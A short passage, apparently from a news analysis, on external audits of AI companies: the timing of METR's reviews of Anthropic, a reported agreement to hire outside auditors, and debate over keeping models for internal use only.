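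Outside checks are also increasing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. A review that long would delay a release by 11 weeks if it began when the model was finished, but might not delay it at all if it ran alongside training.

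A review that runs alongside development can arrive too late to affect it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

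Some employees want to keep future models for internal use only. The public would then wait longer for a new model, perhaps indefinitely, but the company's researchers could still use it to develop the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A check that also covered internal use would address that concern but would slow the research as well as the release.
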